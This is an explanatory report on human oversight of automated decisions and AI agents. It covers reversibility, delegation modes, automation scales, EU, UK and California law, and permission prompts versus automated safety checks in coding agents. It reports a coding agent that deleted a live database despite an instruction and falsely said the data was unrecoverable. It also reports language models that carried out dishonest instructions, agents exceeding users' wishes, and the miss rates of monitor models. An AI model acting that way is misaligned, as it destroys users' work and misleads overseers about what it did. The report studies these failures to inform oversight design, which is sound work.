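**Release with sampling** means the output takes effect immediately and staff later check some cases at random. If 2% of outputs are wrong, a random sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one mistake. Staff still have to recognise the mistake, and they would need a much larger sample to estimate the error rate well.

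**Delay** leaves time between a decision and its effect, so that the person affected can object before it takes effect. It works best for decisions that take something away. A benefits office might wait two weeks before stopping a payment, but it would have no reason to hold back a new one, since this would harm every claimant the system correctly approved.

**Staged release** applies a system or a change to a small group before everyone else. One NZ introduces its agents to small groups of customers first and checks the results. This limits how many people a fault can reach before someone notices, but only if the organisation waits long enough between stages. A wrong price might show up within two weeks, but a hospital would learn little about missed cancers in that time.

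**Recoverable deletion** hides a record and marks it as deleted, but erases it only after a fixed period, perhaps 30 days. Until then, anyone with the right access can restore it. The period has to be limited because people may have a legal right to have their data erased. Programmers get similar protection from version control, which saves each change to a file so that they can return to an earlier version, and from backups, which are separate copies of the data.

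Some actions cannot be reversed by technical means. A bank may be unable to recall a payment, and an email cannot be undone once the recipient has read it. An organisation can still limit the size of the mistake. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company described in IMDA's framework, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director sets a ceiling for the total transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin, and secure hardware blocks any payment outside the agent's authority.

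**Prior approval** is the natural choice for the remaining decisions, but it works well only if the approver has independent information, as the Allegheny screeners did.

### Sorting the actions of AI agents

An agent may carry out hundreds of actions to complete one task, too many for people to consider each one at length. IMDA recommends that organisations require a person's approval at important points, including before irreversible actions such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments. It also recommends that the software refuse by default if nobody is available to approve an action or no policy covers it. IMDA supports this guidance with companies' accounts of their own practice.

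Requiring people to approve every irreversible action might leave more than 99% of AI agents' actions unaffected. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent, such as running a command) from the service through which other companies' software uses its Claude models. About 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, for instance because the agent sent an email to a customer, though this is only a rough guide to how much work the rule would create.

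The figure relies on Claude's classifications, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. They also could not separate real use from tests, and the sample covers only one provider between late 2025 and early 2026. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where saved histories make many changes easy to undo. Long tasks with many file edits also counted more heavily than short ones. An agent that handles benefits or payments would probably take irreversible actions more often.

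A small share of actions can also affect a large share of tasks. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, a task with 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one. The true figure may be much lower, because these calls are probably concentrated in certain kinds of task. Anthropic could not measure it because it could not link the separate calls into whole tasks.

IMDA describes how Dayos, a business software company, sorted its own IT support requests into three tiers. The company scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, went into the lowest tier, where an AI agent deals directly with the employee who asked and a reviewer checks a selection every two weeks. For the 30% in the middle tier, the agent diagnoses the problem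 and proposes a solution, but an engineer has to approve it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes and releases of software to live systems.

The lowest tier may be riskier than it looks. Dayos describes everything in it as fully reversible, including access requests. An administrator can withdraw access in seconds but cannot retrieve what someone copied in the meantime, and attackers do pose as employees who have forgotten their passwords. Checks every two weeks could come too late. IMDA's account gives no figures for mistakes, so readers cannot tell whether this has been a problem in practice.

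How easily an action can be undone depends heavily on the technical arrangements. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He reported that the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no more changes without permission. The agent's messages wrongly stated that nobody could restore the data. Lemkin recovered it with Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state.

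Lemkin's instruction was only text that the agent was supposed to follow. IMDA advises organisations to prefer limits that the agent cannot bypass, such as withholding permission to change a sensitive database. After the incident, Replit's chief executive announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. With that separation, the same command would have destroyed only test data.

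Lemkin could undo the loss with the rollback function, but for a time he believed it was permanent. An organisation that relies on backups should practise restoring them, so that staff learn for themselves, rather than from the agent, how long it takes and what is missing afterwards.

### The 2020 exam grades

Other people may act on a decision before anyone corrects it. This happened in England in 2020, after the government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic. Teachers submitted grades and ranked their pupils in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, then set the final grades with a statistical model that relied heavily on each school's past results. When A-level results came out on 13 August, nearly 40% of grades were lower than those the teachers had submitted.

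Pupils protested, and on 17 August the government and Ofqual abandoned the model. Pupils received the higher of their teachers' grade and the model's. An exam grade is easy to change in a database, and this correction took only four days.

But universities had begun confirming places on 13 August. By the time the grades changed, some courses were full and could not take all the applicants who now met the conditions of their offers. The government lifted its limits on student numbers, which helped, but some students still had to wait a year. In the formula, T was very short and L was large for pupils who had lost a place.

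Staged release would have been difficult because pupils across the country were competing for the same university places. A delay might have worked better. If schools had seen the calculated grades a week or two before universities did, they could have reported obvious mistakes while every place was still open. Scotland had abandoned a similar approach on 11 August, which gave at least some warning.

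The pupils quickly saw that something was wrong because they all received their results on the same day and many had a good idea of what their teachers expected, an advantage that many people lack.

### Where the sorting goes wrong

Organisations have an incentive to put outcomes in too low a class, because the low classes are cheaper. They can also do so by accident. For example, staff might put a request for a missing document in a low class without realising that it can lead to a stopped payment, because the software closes the claim if the claimant doesn't reply. Staff who classify outcomes need to consider everything that could follow, including automatic steps.

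The scheme can still work when a few cases are put in the wrong class. In the benefits illustration, if 1% of the people the office believes to have savings are in fact behind on rent, the group's average expected loss rises from £5 to about £6. That is still well below the £12 at which reviewing everyone would pay for itself. The average reaches £12 when about 7% of the group are in the wrong class. But even a rare error could lead to someone losing their home, so staff should be able to move a case up a class when something about it looks unusual. IMDA suggests a similar rule for agents, under which unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median, triggers a request for approval.

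Small reversible actions can also add up. An expected loss of £5 per case becomes £500,000 over 100,000 cases, and a single fault may produce many of the mistakes on the same day. Daily limits on the number of actions or the total value of payments would help, because they force a pause before the total becomes large, even when each action looks harmless. Later actions can also depend on earlier ones. IMDA gives the example of an agent that invents an inventory figure, which leads to orders for too much or too little stock. Someone can correct the figure in seconds, but the supplier may already have shipped the goods.

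This problem also arises in hiring, where no single employer can see it. One rejection rarely does lasting harm to an applicant who can apply elsewhere. But if many employers use the same screening product, they could all reject the applicant because of the same mistake.

The most serious weakness may be that many corrections depend on a complaint. An office might call a decision reversible because it usually corrects mistakes within ten days of an appeal, but that figure covers only people who appeal. Suppose half of the claimants with savings never appeal, and their payments stay too low for a year. The average mistake then lasts about 188 days instead of ten, and the expected loss rises from £5 to £76 per case. A review costing £6 would now save £38. People may not appeal because they do not know they can, cannot spare the time, or assume the computer is right. Appealing is probably hardest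 for those who are ill or short of money.

An office therefore cannot estimate T from its appeals alone. It has to pick decisions at random, including ones that nobody has challenged, and check them itself.

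## When does a system recommend, and when does it decide?

After an organisation sorts its decisions by how easily it can undo them, it still has to settle who makes each one. Many arrangements fall between a system that only advises and one that acts alone. Suppose an employer's software schedules a rejection email and gives a recruiter two days to stop it. If she is on leave and does nothing, the email goes out, and it seems wrong to say that she made the decision.

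### Scales of automation

Engineers have worked on this problem since at least the 1970s. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Their report is best known for a scale of ten levels of automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave the scale the form that most researchers now use, which is roughly as follows:

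1. The person does everything without help.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion, then acts.
7. The computer acts and always informs the person afterwards.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only if asked.
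9. The computer acts, and its program determines whether the person hears about it.
10. The computer acts and ignores the person.

Levels 5 and 6 can look identical on a screen, with a proposal and a button to reject it. If the person does nothing, the proposal waits at level 5 but takes effect at level 6. An organisation that moves from level 5 to level 6 therefore lets the system decide every case that its staff don't get round to.

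The scale assigns a single level of automation to a whole job. Parasuraman and colleagues instead split the job into four functions, which designers can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. In hiring, these might be collecting application forms, scoring them, choosing whom to interview and sending the emails. An employer could automate the scoring completely and leave the choice to a recruiter.

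Automating an early step in a decision can largely settle a later one. If software scores 400 applications and displays only the top 20, the recruiter still chooses whom to interview, but the software has already removed 95% of the applicants.

Dividing a job this way can also lead designers to assume that people and machines will complement each other. The EDPS calls this assumption misleading and cites the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing expected an automatic system to make structured adjustments to the plane's stabiliser while pilots dealt with less predictable situations. The pilots had too little training and information about the system, and they hesitated or struggled to override it in emergencies. This contributed to two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019.

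AI agents carry out long series of actions, so a scale designed around single decisions fits them less well. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five levels based on the user's role.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | How the user can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request while the user plans the work | Keeps full control throughout |
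| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edits the plan or takes over a task |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice and preferences | Pauses the agent or requests changes |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it is stuck or needs approval | Approves or rejects what the agent proposes |
| 5 | Observer | Makes all the decisions | Uses an emergency off-switch |

The paper illustrates the levels with an agent that writes a report on the economic impact of generative AI. At level 3, the agent might ask the user what she wants from the report. At level 4, it chooses a casual, bulleted format itself and asks her only to confirm it. She can still refuse, but the agent has already narrowed the question to yes or no.

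Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, which developers can make separately from decisions about its capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every action, or let a simple one run unattended. A better model may justify more autonomy, but someone still has to decide to grant it.

This scale defines the "user" as whoever makes the original request, which may be another AI agent. A level-4 system could therefore have an approver without involving a person, which is a problem for human control. The scale also has no role for job applicants or benefit claimants, who never use the agent but are affected by the result.

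The same label can also mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares Feng's levels with an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, in which "consultant" is level 2 and refers to an AI that helps when a person asks. On Feng's scale, it is level 3 and refers to the user, whom the agent consults. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for grading the risks of agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts Feng's levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. An organisation that also uses these levels should define each one, since "level 3" could easily confuse someone who knows a different scale.

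### Choosing who decides

These scales describe the possible arrangements without telling an organisation which one to choose. The matrix from MIT CISR, which sorts decisions by ambiguity and risk, offers an answer for each of four types:

- **Routine decisions** are clear and low-risk, so a company can automate them. At One NZ, an agent selects groups of customers for marketing campaigns.
- **Consequential decisions** are clear, but mistakes are costly. A company can automate them within firm limits if a named person is responsible for the risk. One NZ's agents can upgrade a customer's plan on this basis.
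- **Exploratory decisions** are ambiguous but low-risk, such as choosing ideas for a campaign. Staff can experiment with AI and judge what it produces.
- **Strategic decisions** are ambiguous and high-risk, so people lead. One NZ uses agents to analyse its network and recommend how to manage power, but its managers weigh cost against reliability.

Hiring would often count as strategic, because the data rarely show clearly who the best candidate is and a mistake can be expensive. For strategic decisions, the briefing recommends that people define the problem and learn from the results, while AI supports the stage called "act". But that stage includes gathering information, recommending an action, authorising it and carrying it out, so a company could follow the matrix and still not know whether its software may send a rejection.

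A delegation mode has to specify whether the system recommends or decides in each case. It should state who starts the decision, who sees the evidence first, what happens if the person does nothing, who may override the system, and when the organisation will review the arrangement.

A recruiter might start the decision by opening an application, or the system might score each application on arrival and put a proposal in her queue. If the system starts the decision, the delegation mode should also list the cases it must hand over. The EDPS warns that a system may keep control even when it detects high uncertainty, unless its designers have built in a way to pass the case on. For example, welfare software could alert an official when a claimant's declared income conflicts with their income records.

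Seeing the score before the application may also affect the recruiter's judgement. In the mammography experiments, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. The recruiter may likewise read the application looking for reasons to agree with the score. If she has to record a provisional view before seeing the score, the employer can later tell whether the score changed her mind. But her first view could still be wrong, and she might cling to it, so an employer should compare both orders before choosing one.

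The rule for what happens when a reviewer doesn't respond matters most when staff are short of time. Suppose 300 applications arrive each week and a recruiter has ten hours to read them. At five minutes each, she can read 120. If silence counts as consent, the system alone decides the other 180. If every case waits for her, the backlog grows by 180 a week, and she will be tempted to spend two minutes on each application instead of five. The employer could also default to the outcome that is easier to undo, here an interview, but someone would then have to find time for the interviews.

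The delegation mode should specify which staff may override the system and whether they can change only single cases or also suspend it. When Ofqual used its grading algorithm in 2020, it had an External Advisory Group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. A recruiter who notices the same error in 30 applications needs to be able to stop the scoring, or at least know who can.

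A review should take place on a fixed date, and sooner if the system changes. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the agent's tools or surroundings changed, for example if it gained a tool that could alter a database. An employer can apply the same rule to its own delegation modes without waiting for such a body.

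One NZ may give its marketing agents more autonomy as its teams gain confidence in them. Confidence is weak evidence of accuracy, so the review should also use the results of random checks.

### One hiring tool in three modes

The following table shows how an employer might fill in a delegation mode for a tool that scores applications and suggests whether to interview or reject each applicant. The time limits are illustrative.

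| | Advice mode | Approval mode | Veto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who starts?** | The recruiter opens an application | The system scores applications on arrival | The system scores applications on arrival |
| **Who sees the evidence first?** | The recruiter reads the application and records a provisional view, then sees the score | The recruiter sees the application and the suggestion together | The system analyses the application, and the recruiter can open it during the veto period |
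| **What happens on silence?** | The application stays open, and a manager gets an alert after five working days | Nothing goes out, and a second recruiter gets the case after five working days | The suggestion takes effect after two working days |
| **Who may override?** | The recruiter, without anyone's approval | The recruiter, without anyone's approval | The recruiter beforehand, or a manager afterwards if the job is still open |
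| **When is the review?** | Every six months and after any change to the tool | Every three months and after any change to the tool | Every month and after any change to the tool |

These modes correspond roughly to levels 4, 5 and 6 on the ten-level scale. The employer could use different modes for different outcomes, such as veto mode for invitations and advice mode for rejections, which are harder to undo. That would also reduce the number of applications the recruiter has to read closely.

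The mode used in practice can still differ from the one on paper. If the recruiter in advice mode starts copying the score into the box for her provisional view, the employer is operating something closer to approval mode. Reviewers need to check for this, for example by comparing how long recruiters keep applications open with how long it takes to read one.

### How a recommendation becomes a decision

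Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, introduced the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on whether to charge a suspect or offer a place on Checkpoint, a rehabilitation programme used as an alternative to prosecution. The force aimed Checkpoint at people at moderate risk, so the tool's label mattered a great deal to a suspect's chance of joining.

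The EDPS says officers frequently followed HART's recommendation and calls this a classic case of automation bias, but it gives no figure. Even a high figure would be difficult to interpret. Suppose officers agreed with the tool in 95% of cases. If they would have agreed in 94% without seeing its output, it made almost no difference. If they would have agreed in only 60%, it changed about a third of their decisions. To tell the two cases apart, a police force would need to know what officers thought before they saw the risk label. The Durham case therefore shows how a recommendation could become a decision in practice, but it is weak evidence of how often that happened.

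The EDPS uses the term "quasi-automation" for decisions that people make under the influence of a system's recommendations. A system can shape such a decision before the person sees anything, by selecting which data matter and drawing inferences from them. People may also accept its output because they feel unqualified to challenge it. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants organisations to presume that the process is automated and oversee it accordingly. This precaution seems sensible, because an organisation that assumes its staff make the decisions has little reason to check this.

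### How the law draws the line

The EDPS's presumption is practical advice with no legal force. The main EU rule is Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Organisations can make such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. When they rely on a contract or consent, they must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

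In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union gave the word "decision" a broad meaning in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her an outline but withheld the details, and argued that it only supplied information to lenders, who made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low.

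The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, applicants could be left without an explanation of the score. SCHUFA could refuse to give one because it had made no decision, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The Court set no threshold for "strongly". The case also concerned a score that one company supplied to another, whereas many employers run a scoring tool themselves. Still, the reasoning seems to apply fairly well to an employer whose recruiters almost never depart from the score. Such an employer could reply that the tool is very good, but to support this it would need evidence that recruiters looked at other information and sometimes changed the outcome because of it.

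The EU's AI Act covers many systems that recommend as well as those that decide. It classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, and a scoring tool remains high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final decision. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

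For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, the Act nearly prescribes a delegation mode. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement for some police, border and asylum work. If the two people do nothing, the match has no effect. The Act lets most other organisations choose what happens when nobody responds to a system's output.

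The duties for hiring tools were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Article 22 of the GDPR still applies, so employers cannot let software reject applicants without safeguards.

The United Kingdom has replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. This test is more explicit than the EU's, but the UK restricts solely automated decisions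 less. Organisations can generally automate significant decisions if they inform the people affected and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

California gives the most concrete definition of when a system decides. Its privacy agency's regulations apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. A business can claim human involvement only if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A business that does not meet this test must give people notice and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

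A separate set of California regulations, in force since October 2025, applies discrimination law to automated systems in employment, including those that only help a person decide. An employer could therefore keep its recruiters involved enough to avoid the privacy agency's rules and still be liable if a system's recommendations discriminate.

These laws would probably treat the three hiring modes differently. In veto mode, the software alone decides about every applicant whose file nobody opens, and the possibility of a veto is unlikely to change that. Whether approval mode counts as a human decision depends on what recruiters do, because someone who spends ten seconds on each application can hardly have analysed other relevant information. Advice mode is the most likely to count as a human decision, provided recruiters read the applications first. Regulators and courts have not yet tested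 most of these distinctions, so an employer should take legal advice before relying on them.

### Giving a system its instructions

Laws on human involvement mostly concern the person who checks a system's output, but people also affect a decision when they instruct the system. A team led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin tested whether the way people give instructions affects their honesty. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments, the first of which involved 597 Americans.

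Each participant saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for every point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and reporting a six every time earned 60. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the others delegated the task to a simple program in one of three ways:

- They wrote a rule for what to report after each possible roll.
- They chose one of three sets of examples to train the program on, showing honest reporting, occasional cheating or constant cheating.
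- They set a dial with seven positions between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

About 95% of the people who reported for themselves were honest, compared with about 75% of those who wrote rules and about half of those who chose training examples. Only 12% to 16% of the people who set a goal chose the honest setting. In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. The results were very similar, although the delegation figures cover only the half or so who chose to delegate.

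The researchers had expected people to be less honest when they could get the program to cheat without spelling out how, for example by turning a dial towards profit, than when they had to ask for a lie explicitly with a rule such as "if the roll is 1, report 6". But even the people who wrote rules were less honest than those who reported the rolls themselves, which the researchers had not predicted.

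The figure for goal-setting may exaggerate the difference. Only one of the seven dial positions counted as honest, so a person who chose at random would have looked honest about 14% of the time. Some participants may have picked a middle setting because it seemed balanced. The main findings still held when the researchers analysed the reported die rolls instead of these categories, so the counting method probably does not explain the whole effect.

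Participants in later experiments wrote instructions in ordinary language, as people do with a chatbot. About a quarter asked for some cheating in the die-roll task, close to the share among those who wrote rules. They did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked other people. In a tax task, where the tax went to the Red Cross, participants intended machines to declare 82.9% of their income on average, slightly less than the 85.0% they intended people to declare.

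Across the two tasks, human agents fully carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat, even though refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task. These models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more or less often. But an employer that replaces junior staff with AI agents may lose people who would have objected to a dishonest instruction, and it should not assume that the software will refuse it.

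Köbis and colleagues cite earlier research in which behaviour in die-roll tasks predicted fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive sales practices. Their own experiments assigned people at random to the different ways of delegating, so they are good evidence that the type of instruction can change what people ask for. The percentages are much less likely to carry over to workplaces. At most 25 cents was at stake, the participants worked alone, and nobody faced dismissal or had to explain the result to a colleague. They also cheated for their own gain, whereas a manager might set an aggressive sales target to please her superiors and never think of it as cheating.

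Employers have to give agents goals because nobody can write a rule for every situation, but they can add specific prohibitions, such as "never tell a customer that an offer ends today unless it does". In experiments, an explicit ban on misreporting, placed at the end of the user's instructions, reduced cheating by language models more than general reminders about honesty did. Employers should also record who set the goal as part of the delegation mode, so that person cannot later claim that the system chose the method.

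## Does approving each action of an AI agent keep a person in control?

An employer that gives an AI agent a goal also has to decide how closely someone should watch its actions. One option is to have a person approve every action. Most of the evidence on whether this works comes from programmers, whose agents were among the first in wide use. A coding agent reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands, which are written instructions to the computer. Before a step that could do damage, it can show a permission prompt, a request for a person to approve that one action, and wait until someone answers.

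Requiring a person's consent for every risky action doesn't give them complete control, because people approve nearly every prompt. In the largest experiment so far, most people approved a command that was plainly dangerous.

### The modes on offer

Coding tools offer five main arrangements, and users can combine some of them:

- The person approves each action that could change something.
- The person approves a plan, and the agent then carries it out.
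- A second AI model screens the agent's actions and blocks those it judges too risky.
- The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can reach the internet.
- The agent skips the checks.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for approval before it edited a file or ran a command. In August 2026 the company began to make "auto mode" the default, in which a second model screens the agent's actions. The change first covered individual and team plans, and version 2.1.283 extended it to every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Users and organisations can still choose another mode.

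OpenAI's agent, Codex, relies more on the sandbox. It normally works inside the project folder without internet access, and asks when it needs to go beyond those limits. A user can send these requests to a second model instead of answering them herself. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this as a change of reviewer that gives the agent no new permissions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them. The second model approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases and asked the user in the other three, so she saw three prompts instead of 720.

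Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, also calls its check Auto-review. Before deciding whether to block a command, the model behind the check can open the files that the command would run. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the check blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats include at least one interruption.

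| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What runs without review** | Reading files and editing files in the project | Actions that stay inside the sandbox | Many actions on an approved list or in a sandbox |
| **Who reviews the rest by default** | A second model | The user | A second model, for new users |
| **What follows a block** | The agent tries another way or asks the user; after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval | The agent tries another way or asks the user; after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews, Codex stops the current task | The agent gets an explanation and tries another way; some blocks reach the user |

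These checks also limit how a user can override the system. In Codex, a user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one retry. The second model then reviews the action again, with her approval as part of its input, and can still refuse if the organisation's policy does not let users overrule that kind of refusal. Claude Code has a similar category of refusals for actions such as sending secrets outside the company. To go ahead, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

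Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check by a second model, which sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It does not see the agent's explanations, so they cannot sway it towards approval. A fast first pass flags anything suspicious, and a slower pass reasons about the flagged actions. The decision depends mainly on whether the user authorised the action. If the user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a project), the check should stop the agent from deleting branches on the shared server, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

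### The August 2026 experiment

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that compared the check with people. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work in a test environment rather than on their own projects. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

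Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only auto mode stopped and how many only the tester stopped. The remaining figures follow by subtraction.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

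If either the tester or the check could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than the check alone. A second reviewer is most useful when she notices what the first one misses, and these testers rarely did. They refused about 5% of the commands that the check allowed and about 15% of those it blocked. Perhaps the commands that the check allowed also looked more harmless to people, although six refusals are too few to be sure.

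The testers also got worse as they went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's results stayed the same. Fatigue is the most obvious explanation, but testers who clicked through quickly may have reached 50 prompts more often than careful ones, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the research company chose the moment of the swap at random. Fatigue cannot be the whole problem, because about five in six testers approved the command even when they were fresh.

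*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) argues that sending a reviewer 500 actions a day can be less safe than sending her five, because every prompt uses up some of her attention. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day, five of them dangerous. If the reviewer sees all 500 and refuses 5% of the dangerous ones, she stops one every four days. If software sends her only 20 actions, including four of the dangerous ones, and she refuses 17% of those four, she stops about two every three days. She stops nearly three times as many dangerous actions with 4% of the prompts, but she still approves most of the dangerous ones she sees.

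### How far the result carries

Anthropic ran the experiment to support a change to its own product, and the change has commercial benefits because agents that pause less can take on longer tasks. The result is still worth considering, since the gap between 13.6% and 89% is much too large to be chance and the company published figures that let readers check its arithmetic. But its article did not list the commands, so outsiders cannot judge how dangerous each one looked.

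The setting may have made people look less careful than they are. Testers working in someone else's environment have nothing to lose and may reasonably assume that no command there can do real harm. A programmer who sees a command that would delete her own company's database has a much stronger reason to stop and read it, and she knows which database matters. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than programmers normally are. Nobody can tell from this experiment which effect was larger.

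The experiment also measured only how often the check caught unsafe commands, and Anthropic doesn't report how often it blocked safe ones. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100%, so the 89% means little without that second figure. Anthropic reported in its earlier article that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by agents working for its staff, but it has changed the check since then.

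Even if a check wrongly blocks only 0.4% of safe actions, most of its blocks can be mistakes, because dangerous actions are rare. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, 100,000 actions would include 100 dangerous ones. The check would stop 89 of them and also block about 400 safe actions, so more than four in five of its blocks would be mistakes. This trade-off may still be worthwhile. Anthropic says that after a mistaken block the agent usually needs just one more attempt, whereas a missed dangerous command could permanently destroy data. The trade-off would be worse if the agent often gave up on legitimate work.

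The check also did somewhat worse on real cases than on the planted commands. Anthropic collected 52 actions in which its agents had gone beyond what a user wanted, and auto mode missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the second model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action. Its August article still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

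Nobody appears to have repeated the August experiment independently. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) had already tested auto mode on tasks that deliberately left the limits of the user's permission unclear. Auto mode missed significantly more dangerous actions than Anthropic had reported, particularly because the agent could do damage by editing project files, which the check does not review. The tasks were harder than everyday work, so the results are better evidence of where the check fails than of how often it fails.

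In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's article, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that an automated check is better than constant requests for approval. But he points out that the check missed 11% of the planted commands, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider safety claims. He would rather run agents without access to anything they could badly damage.

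### What people do with prompts at work

Anthropic's usage data show that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate alone doesn't prove that they review carelessly, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% if that share of the commands were safe and useful.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which is better evidence that they read them. Many of these rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, since users may prefer another design or want the agent to do less, but they still show that users are forming their own views.

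Many users have turned off some or all approval prompts. By June 2026, 62% had at some point skipped all permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff let Codex run any command starting with "python" without approval, which allows almost any program. Without an automated check, these people would often have no check at all, so it matters less how that check compares with a careful human reviewer.

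Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for severity and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as the deletion of records from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's collection of customer accounts, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto says he leaves auto mode and verifies each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. If others do the same, the most dangerous work ends up in the manual group, which would raise its rate of harm even if people and the check were equally good at preventing harm.

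The figures also leave out how often the safety systems flagged each kind of session. If they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious unrequested harm would occur in about 63 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 72 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, which reverses the order. These flagging rates are invented, but nobody can rule out a similar reversal without the real ones.

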